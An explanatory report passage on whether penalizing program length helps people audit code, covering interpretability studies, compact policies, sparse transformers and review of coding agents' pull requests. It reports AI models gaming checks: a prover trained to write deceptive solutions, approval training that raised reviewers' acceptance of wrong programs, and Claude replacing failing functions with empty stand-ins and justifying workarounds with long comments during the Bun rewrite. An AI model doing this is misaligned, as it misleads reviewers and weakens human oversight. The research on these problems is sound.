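Another measure of length might discourage confusing code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared readers' brain and body responses with a language model's surprisal, which is higher for less probable code. Surprisal peaked in the same places as the readers' responses, and higher peaks went with stronger responses. A description length based on the model's probabilities could therefore favour the plainer version of a program even if it has more tokens. An experiment with readers would have to confirm this, because the extra tokens also add bits.

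In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) asked 14 programmers to talk through eight of these tiny programs each. Some got the right answer despite misunderstanding the code, and some who understood the pattern got the wrong answer because of something else in the program. The error rates in the earlier experiments are therefore an imperfect measure of confusion.

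The code in all these experiments was terse but not deliberately obscure. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found that deliberate obscurity generally slows readers down and tends to make them less accurate. Even short code can be written to mislead a reviewer.

### A penalty fitted to readers' answers

A designer can question readers and build the penalty from their answers instead of assuming which features confuse people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) does this for mathematical formulas, which genetic programming can evolve in the same way as programs.

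The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas and gave an online quiz to students, academics and social media users. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Four questions tested whether they could work out a formula's output or recognise its graph. The other four asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays within bounds.

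The researchers grouped formulas with the same features and multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, scaled from 0 to 1. A linear fit to the 73 resulting data points gave this estimate of interpretability, as a percentage:

79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5o − 3.4a − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, o is the number of operations, a is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic (such as sine and square root), and c is the number of times one of those operations is applied directly to the result of another.

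Size has little effect by comparison. The formula sin(cos(x)) has three nodes, two operations, both non-arithmetic, and one direct composition, so its estimate is 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2. A formula with 15 nodes that contains only additions and multiplications has seven operations, so its estimate is 79.1 − 3.0 − 3.5 = 72.6. The second formula should be easier to interpret, but a penalty on nodes alone would favor the first.

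Virgolin and colleagues then ran genetic programming with two objectives, low error and high estimated interpretability, and compared it with a version that minimized error and the number of nodes. They ran each version 50 times on each of 13 data sets. On nine of them, the most accurate formulas on each Pareto front had significantly lower error on new data when the search used the learned interpretability measure than when it used the number of nodes.

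Some of that advantage comes from allowing longer formulas. The table shows median results on two data sets, where always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The penalty is how many points the learned measure subtracts from 79.1.

| Data set | Second objective | Position on the front | Nodes | Penalty | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | Learned measure | Near the most accurate end | 13 | 5.5 | 0.501 |
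| Airfoil | Learned measure | Middle | 5 | 2.0 | 0.565 |
| Airfoil | Number of nodes | Near the most accurate end | 5 | 2.3 | 0.566 |
| Tower | Learned measure | Near the most accurate end | 9 | 3.8 | 0.290 |
| Tower | Learned measure | Middle | 5 | 2.0 | 0.371 |
| Tower | Number of nodes | Near the most accurate end | 6 | 8.4 | 0.373 |

On Airfoil, both versions found five-node formulas with almost the same error, so the learned measure did better only because it kept longer ones. On Tower, the learned measure helped more. It found formulas with almost the same error but a much lower penalty, because counting nodes penalizes a sine no more than an addition. Its most accurate formulas had both a lower error and a lower penalty.

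The method is promising, but the linear fit explains only about half the variation in the survey results. Nobody quizzed readers about the evolved formulas, so the claim that these are easier to interpret rests on the learned measure and the researchers' own judgement. A search that optimises the measure may also find formulas that score well but still confuse people. A second survey, on the evolved formulas, would test for this.

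### Do simple models help people catch errors?

In experiments published in 2021, with 3,800 participants in total, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested two separate abilities, predicting what a model will do and noticing when it is wrong. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added up the results. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the prediction.

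People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely when those predictions were good, and people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. One test case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which a model will overprice if it adds a fixed amount for every bathroom. The researchers suggest that the extra information on the screen distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

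These experiments are evidence against assuming that a visible, simple model makes its users vigilant. They aren't strong evidence against auditing short programs, because participants judged one apartment at a time and weren't asked to approve or reject the model. An auditor can look at the weight on bathrooms and test the model on an apartment with too many of them. The experiments do suggest giving auditors unusual cases to try, since they may not think of such cases just from reading the rule.

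In 2019, Isaac Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity slow people down. About 900 people answered questions about sets of if-then rules describing the diets or medical treatments of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a rule set's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether changing one input would change the answer.

The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same terms appeared. New concepts slowed people down most, followed by the size of the rule set. Repeated terms had little effect. Accuracy changed less than response time, which resembles the results for cognitive complexity.

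These results show a problem with penalizing length alone. A program that repeats a ten-token condition five times uses 50 tokens on it. Storing the condition once under a new name takes 12 tokens, and using the name five times takes five more, for a total of 17. A length penalty therefore favors the named version, even though repetition barely slowed Lage's participants and new concepts slowed them most. A descriptive name might make up for this, but a token penalty doesn't favor descriptive names over others of the same length.

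### Training for solutions that people can check

A reward can also measure checkability directly. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on school mathematics problems in a game with a smaller model, the verifier. The larger model sometimes had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it. The verifier learned from both, so it became harder to fool over successive rounds.

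People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the honest solutions more accurately, although the training had used only the small verifier and no human judgements. But they became worse at spotting errors in solutions the model had written to deceive.

The honest solutions were also correct less often than those of a model trained only for correctness. The checkable model's accuracy improved only about half as much, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. But when people checked solutions from a model trained heavily for correctness alone, they made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised solutions.

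The decoupled prover-verifier game, proposed in 2026, tries to avoid the tax by training one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions in a form that a verifier can check, while keeping the original answers. This resembles simplifying a program after the search instead of penalizing length during it. As with any explanation written afterwards, the rewritten solution may not be faithful to the original reasoning. For code, an auditor can avoid part of this problem by deploying the rewritten program and discarding the original.

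Rewarding a model for people's approval can make its code harder to check. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training made a model more convincing without making it better at a set of programming problems. After the training, the rate at which reviewers with limited time accepted incorrect programs rose by about 18 percentage points. Adding a length penalty wouldn't solve this problem, because the reward would still favor approval over correctness.

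### Experts who inspect evolved programs

Most of these experiments gave people one piece of code at a time, but someone overseeing a search such as AlphaEvolve has to compare many related programs. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students as they explored 50 programs evolved by a similar system, ShinkaEvolve.

All eight experts could read code fluently, but they most wanted to know the idea behind each program, and they couldn't get that from the code and scores. Two of them found the language model's short descriptions of its changes the most helpful information available, though the interface made these easy to miss. Another expert, a co-author of the paper, routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. A penalty that removes such descriptions would save characters but take away what these readers valued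 most.

The researchers built an interface that summarises the whole collection of programs, compares their strategies and explains individual lines. Twelve people, three of whom had taken part in the interviews, tried both this interface and ShinkaEvolve's own. On a seven-point scale, they rated their understanding at 6.20 on average with the new interface and 4.65 with ShinkaEvolve's. They also reported a lower mental workload with the new interface. The feature they rated highest was a chatbot that explains the code.

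The interface made no program shorter, so better presentation can apparently provide some of the benefit people hope to get from a length penalty. However, participants rated their own understanding, and in the study by Scalabrino and colleagues about three in ten claims to understand were wrong. Participants had to look for weaknesses in the evaluators, but the published comparison covers their ratings and workload, not how many weaknesses they found. Liang and colleagues also warn that the generated explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors. Someone could measure how well each interface helps people find weaknesses by planting known exploits among the evolved programs and counting how many of them people find.

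### When the people being scored can read the rule

The shop managers who shifted sales between days were gaming a published rule. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight studied this kind of gaming in a large field experiment in Kenya, which they published in 2020.

Some lenders there use data from people's phones to decide who gets a loan. The researchers built an app that recorded how participants used their phones, and paid them according to a scoring rule applied to the data. They told some participants how the rule worked. They also paid people to change particular behaviours, to measure how hard each was to change.

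A simple model shows why this difficulty matters. Suppose a rule pays someone β shillings for each additional call they make, and making m more calls than usual costs them c × m²/2 shillings in money and trouble. They gain most by making β/c more calls, which raises the payment by β²/c shillings. If β = 6 and c = 2, they make three more calls and receive 18 more shillings.

The score now partly measures how easily people can make more calls, because how hard it is to make them, c, varies from person to person. Someone with c = 1 gains 36 shillings, while someone with c = 6 gains only 6. If everyone's payment rose by 18 shillings instead, the rule would still rank people correctly, and the lender could subtract 18.

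By the same arithmetic, a short rule can be easier to game than a longer one. Suppose the lender spreads the weight of 6 evenly over three behaviours, each with c = 2. Each behaviour now has a weight of 2, so a person changes each by one unit and gains 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 shillings in total, a third of the earlier gain. But if all three behaviours predict repayment equally well, a penalty on length favours a rule that uses only one of them. The longer rule loses its advantage if one action changes all three behaviours at once, as when a few more calls also raise the number of contacts and airtime use.

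Björkegren and colleagues kept their rules transparent but put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change, even if these were good predictors before anyone had a reason to change them. In the experiment, these rules made better decisions than rules from standard machine learning when people could respond to the rules. A published rule can therefore still be useful, but the designer needs to know how people can change their behaviour, which ordinary training data don't show.

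A complexity penalty doesn't account for how easily people can fake or change a behaviour. It treats a behaviour that anyone can fake in a minute the same as one that takes years to change if both take the same number of tokens.

Some changes people make in response to a rule are real improvements rather than gaming. In 2019, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed how a scoring rule can lead people to put effort into such improvements instead of appearances. The shop chain's published rule works as intended if managers respond to the bonus by making bad days profitable. If moving a sale is easier, they will do that instead, and shortening the rule won't change which is easier.

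## Benchmark comparisons of compact programs and unrestricted models

A rule short enough to audit may perform worse than a longer one. The loss in performance ranges from none to nearly total, depending on the task and how well the search works.

### Compact policies for games and robots

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that chooses an agent's next action. Most policies are neural networks, but a policy can also be a short program. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 small policies on reward, running time and size.

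They started with neural networks that already played well and trained small "students" to imitate them. A student that learns only from situations the network gets into never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In the methods that worked better, the student plays, the researchers record what the network would have done in each situation the student reached, and they refit the student to all the records so far. They tried four kinds of student:

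- linear policies, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and take the action with the highest sum
- decision trees
- oblique decision trees, whose questions can combine several inputs
- small neural networks

Kohler and colleagues then "unfolded" each student into plain Python that does one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same kind took about the same time to run however many parameters they had. The time per action is a proxy for the work of tracing one decision by hand, and the size in bytes is a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. A large tree can be quick to run because each decision follows only one path through it. Finally, for each task, they ran the best policy of each kind for 100 new episodes on the same processor.

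One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With p for position and v for velocity, its scores for the three actions are:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car rolling right at 0.01 gets scores of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car rolls left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. An auditor can work out from nine numbers that the policy tends to push the car in the direction it is already moving.

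On eight classic control tasks, student policies trained to imitate neural networks almost always matched them. On simulated robots and Atari games, the average student fell short, although some fairly compact policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17. No student solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs and 18 possible actions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had reported that its tree programs matched their neural teachers, so results depend on the tasks and the method.

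No type of policy had the best trade-off between simplicity and reward on every task. A small neural network did best on LunarLander and a tree did best on Pong. Policies for LunarLander could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, while only the simpler policies solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues also used a solver to prove that small networks would never take a given action in a given range of situations, and the time this took grew exponentially with the networks' complexity.

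The failure on Seaquest doesn't prove that no compact policy can play it. The experiment produced only about 400 Atari policies, all of them imitations, and an imitator can fail to copy a complicated strategy even if a simpler one would have worked.

### Do programs cope better with new conditions?

Better performance outside the training conditions could make up for a short program's lower score in training. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reported this advantage for programs that drive a simulated racing car. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better on new tracks because they drove more slowly, so the researchers trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to forward speed.

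| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

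On the training tracks, the program's laps took 13 and 45 per cent longer than the original network's, but the program finished every new track. Most of the cautious networks that had learned their training track also finished the new ones, sometimes faster than the program. However, training them was less reliable, since only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg.

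Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would crash on new tracks too if the search had maximised speed on the training tracks better. If so, the programs generalised because the search was weak, and a stronger search could remove this benefit without making the programs longer.

In Karel, a grid world, the programs had received information only about the cells next to the agent, while some of the networks they beat had received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited input plus a record of its last action. After training on grids no larger than 12 × 12, the network scored perfectly on 100 × 100 grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs. A designer can therefore get some of the benefit of a short program by removing inputs that might mislead a network, though the network remains hard to read.

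The results were mixed on a task in which a car has to leave a parking space. Networks succeeded from 86 per cent of starting positions in training but only 18 per cent when the space was tighter. Programs succeeded from 26 per cent in training and 16 per cent in the tighter space. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test positions, but none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues also built mazes with few walls, where an agent needs to remember which cells it has visited. A network with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1. FunSearch, using an open language model, wrote a breadth-first search after 21 rounds, and this program scored 1 on both the 20 × 20 training mazes and 100 × 100 mazes. However, this was a single run. The program also assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, so it wasn't solving quite the same problem as the network. Breadth-first search is also a textbook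 algorithm that the language model had almost certainly seen.

### Accuracy and leaves in decision trees

A decision tree, whose size is its number of leaves, is a common compact model for tabular data. The MONK's problems are small artificial benchmarks on which we can calculate exactly how accuracy depends on the number of leaves. In the first problem, a case is positive if its first two attributes are equal or its fifth attribute has its first value. The best trees of each size have the following accuracy over all 432 possible cases.

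| Leaves | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 7 | 100% |

*Branches* (2024), which presents an algorithm for finding optimal sparse trees, also reports a perfect tree with six questions and seven leaves. With a penalty of λ per leaf, the seven-leaf tree scores best when λ is below 0.05, and the two-leaf tree scores best when it is above. A small increase in λ can therefore reduce accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. No value of λ selects the trees with four or six leaves, though a Pareto front would include both.

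In the second problem, a case is positive if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. The optimal tree in *Branches* needs 32 questions to classify the data perfectly, although the rule fits in one line of Python, `sum(x == 1 for x in xs) == 2`. A limit of ten leaves would lower accuracy only because decision trees have no operation for counting.

Poor search can also make small trees look less accurate than they can be. The usual method, greedy search, picks the question that helps most right away, then does the same in each branch. Suppose a case is positive if exactly one of two conditions holds, and each holds half the time, independently of the other. Asking about either condition alone doesn't help, so a greedy search with a penalty per leaf stops at one leaf with 50 per cent accuracy, even though a tree with four leaves would always be right.

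*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons on real data in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 10 on some data sets. To choose the questions near the top of a tree, the paper's method considers combinations of them and fills in the lower levels greedily. On bicycle rental data, it took about 10 seconds to find trees comparable to those an optimal method found in about 1,000 seconds. Kohler and colleagues grew their trees greedily, so their results may overstate how much reward one has to give up to use a small tree.

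### Why noisy data favour simple models

A small decision tree often does about as well as a much more complicated model on records about people, such as loan applications or arrests. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest.

Their argument starts with noise in the outcomes, which makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. Performance on the training data then becomes a worse guide to performance on new data. Analysts notice this when they validate their models, and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. In that class, a larger fraction of the models perform nearly as well as the best one, so it is more likely that some of them are simpler still.

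Noise also helps simple models by narrowing the gap in error between them and complex ones. Suppose a simple model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a complex one in 5 per cent. If a random fifth of the yes-or-no outcomes are reversed, a model with error e has a new error of e + 0.2(1 − 2e). The errors rise to 26 and 23 per cent, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. If the Rashomon set includes every model within four points of the best, the simple model is now in the set.

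Whether the gap has really shrunk depends on the source of the noise. If chance events decide whether a borrower repays, no model can predict them, and the simple model is only three percentage points less accurate. If clerks entered the wrong outcomes, the true gap is still five points, and the faulty records make it look smaller. Semenova and colleagues think real data contain both kinds of noise.

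They tested parts of the argument on 19 data sets. As trees got deeper or linear models used more features, good models became a smaller fraction of all the models in the class. When they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 data sets, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. Noise may also help explain why the short rock-paper-scissors programs predicted people's moves as well as a neural network did.

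There can be many good trees. Babbar and colleagues used a penalty of 0.02 per leaf and looked for trees whose penalized error was within 0.01 of the best. They found at least 27 in data on repeat arrests, 528 in data on home loans and 850 in data on spam. This lets a designer choose a tree that is easier to explain or harder to game while adding at most 0.01 to the penalized error. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a newer method for finding such sets of trees.

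Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Having many good models also doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that accuracy and simplicity don't conflict if there is enough noise and simple models can approximate complex ones well enough, but warns that the effect may be weaker without noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) finds that most real tabular data sets seem to have many good models, but notes that it is easy to construct data sets with very few. Code usually has to meet an exact specification, so there is less reason to expect a short program to be nearly as good as a long one.

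### Choosing a formula from a Pareto front

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Britain's Highway Code provides a small example. It gives typical stopping distances of 12, 23, 36, 53, 73 and 96 metres for cars travelling at 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 miles per hour. Let v be the speed in tens of miles per hour, and allow only constants, addition and multiplication. Fitting the constants by least squares gives this front:

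| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Fall in log error per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.8 | 1 | 836 | |
| 11.6v | 3 | 105 | 1.04 |
| 2.03v² | 5 | 11.2 | 1.12 |
| v(2.91 + 1.54v) | 7 | 0.044 | 2.76 |
| 0.60 + v(2.63 + 1.57v) | 9 | 0.038 | 0.08 |

The straight line 16.8v − 26.6, with five nodes and an error of 15.4, isn't on the front because 2.03v² has the same size and a lower error.

PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program by Miles Cranmer, has a rule for choosing from such a front. It discards formulas whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest, then picks the remaining formula with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per added unit of complexity. Here the error limit is 0.057, which leaves the last two formulas, and the seven-node formula has the larger fall by a wide margin.

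That formula also makes physical sense. A car travels a distance proportional to its speed while the driver reacts, and a distance roughly proportional to the square of its speed while braking. The longest formula fits slightly better but gives a stopping distance of 0.6 metres at zero speed. Rounding to whole metres would alone produce a mean squared error of about 0.08, so the longest formula's advantage is too small to be meaningful.

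A weighted sum of error and size would work here too. Any λ between about 0.003 and 5.6 per node selects the same formula, because the error falls steeply up to seven nodes and then hardly at all. Other fronts have no such bend. On the one Virgolin and colleagues evolved for the Airfoil data, log error fell by only about 0.015 per added node. In such cases the choice depends on how much accuracy the user will give up for a shorter formula.

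### Neural networks with few connections

A neural network is also a program, with its weights as constants, so a designer can try to simplify it too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. They capped the number of non-zero weights by setting all but the largest in each matrix to zero after each training step, and gradually lowered the cap until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Penalizing an estimate of the number of non-zero weights instead gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

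Gao and colleagues compared sparse models with ordinary, dense ones on 20 simple tasks they wrote, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it well with the rest of the network fixed at its average activity. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

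The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another neuron's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

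Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, then compares the result with a threshold. Long texts dilute this average, as they did in the probes that averaged token scores. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An auditor who tested only short lists could easily miss this flaw, which the researchers found by studying the small circuit.

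Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this comes from hardware, because the fastest parts of modern AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also couldn't keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

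For a model with a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, it also lengthens the model's description, which has to specify where each non-zero weight is. Ten times as many possible positions add about 3.3 bits per non-zero weight.

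Small circuits still take work to understand. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three they studied closely, which they had chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. But these separate explanations don't amount to an account of what the weights do together.

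### Tasks with no short program to find

The stopping-distance formula is short because two physical effects account for all six distances. Other tasks depend on a great many details that can't be worked out from one another. Suppose a program must answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers have no pattern. Information theory gives the approximate number of bits it needs to get all but a share e of them right:

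10,000 × (1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e))

| Answers right | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1,900 |
| 90% | 5,300 |
| 99% | 9,200 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

This front has no bend where a designer can stop cheaply. Any shorter program must get more answers wrong, however clever the search is.

Language contains many details that no short rule captures. German nouns ending in -ung are nearly always feminine, but no rule explains why a spoon is masculine, a fork feminine and a knife neuter. A program that writes German has to store such details, along with the meanings of words and the facts it needs about people, places and events.

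Vision has a similar problem. A program that recognizes dogs must cope with different breeds, poses and lighting, and no small set of pixels determines whether an image shows a dog. Nobody has proved that a short vision program is impossible. But the 426-bit description of ResNet-152 doesn't show that one exists, because it leaves out the training images that supply the details, and following it produces millions of weights that are as hard to read as the original ones.

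Gao and colleagues say capable language models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a length penalty would either remove the capability or push the details somewhere the penalty doesn't count.

The compact Atari policies avoided this problem because Kohler and colleagues gave them object positions instead of screen pixels. Separate software located the objects, and its size didn't count towards the policies' size. An auditor who reads a short Pong policy can learn how the paddle responds to the ball's reported position, but not whether that position is correct.

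## Observations of code written by deployed coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. It usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into a project's main code. A length penalty could make each change quicker to read, but agents also affect how many changes there are and whether anyone reads them.

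### How much code reaches reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI, though the researchers couldn't see how it labelled them.

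Developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46 per cent, and the rest of the doubling reflects company-wide trends.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Much of the reviewing moved to software.

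| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

There were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. If the shares in the table start from the same months, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99. People were therefore reviewing more changes, but many more changes also went through without human review.

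The usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

Flat revert rates are some evidence that the code wasn't obviously broken. But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo it. The revert rate can stay at 2 per cent while the share of faulty changes doubles from 4 to 8 per cent, if the proportion of them that people catch and revert falls from a half to a quarter. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality, and warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A program that special-cases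 its tests could easily escape a revert, because nothing fails until it runs on a case the tests don't cover.

Changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month. They also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations working on AI and finds traceable AI use in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of its period. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so it may come from who uses AI most. The review rate was lowest, under 30 per cent,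 for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, but it was already only about half for the same contributors in early 2024.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people write with AI close without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although all five agents' work merged faster. *Comprehension Audits* finds that human comments per thousand lines fell. The last two findings can both hold if pull requests are getting longer.

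### Reading a million lines

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much faster code can be written than read. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig code, not counting comments. In May 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude translated it into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That engineer, Jarred Sumner, reported these figures himself, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

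The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute around the clock, or 191 a minute for eight hours a day. Assuming a more comfortable pace of one line every five seconds, he would have needed about 1,400 hours, or 175 eight-hour days. Even if a penalty had halved the length of the code, he would have had to read 96 lines a minute for eight hours a day to finish in 11 days.

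Sumner read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on other checks. Bun already had a large test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and it made more than a million individual checks on each platform. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and they were told to assume the change was wrong. When a problem kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions for the whole process instead of fixing the code by hand.

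He also asked for a translation that kept the old program's structure, so that anyone who knew the Zig code could follow the Rust. This made the new code easier to audit without making it shorter. A strong length penalty would have rewarded every rewrite that saved a few lines, even if it made the Rust less like the Zig.

The resemblance between the Zig and Rust code could also mislead. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a call inside Zig's `assert` runs in every version of the program, but Rust removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from the version that users get. One call that updated a list of files therefore silently stopped running for users, though it still worked in the developers' own version.

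Early in the project, when the goal was to get every part to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. These stand-ins are shorter than working functions, so a length penalty would have favoured them. Claude also began writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He reports that both problems stopped within hours. A rule against long comments could teach an agent to keep the workaround and drop the comment, as Jiang and colleagues' model did in training, but here the tests separately checked whether the functions worked.

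### How agents' code changes as they extend it

Translating a program starts from a design that people have already made. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, studied what happens when agents must build on their own designs. The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text, then extends it to other languages and more complex searches. At each checkpoint, the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the tests.

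The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass of

cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, the same limit McCabe set for human programmers. For example, a function with a complexity of 4 and nine lines has a mass of 4 × 3 = 12, and one with a complexity of 19 and 100 lines has a mass of 190. A program with ten of the first kind and one of the second has an erosion of 190/310, or 0.61.

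Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models and compared their code with 473 Python projects from public repositories.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose overall | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose overall | 77% | 53% |

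A step is a checkpoint for agents and a sampled commit (a saved change) for people. A checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit may alter a few lines, so the rates of growth aren't strictly comparable. The last two rows avoid part of this problem and show a small difference in verbosity. People's projects also become more repetitive with age, but they start from a much lower level.

In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options, while the last used its own code, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Across all the agents, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

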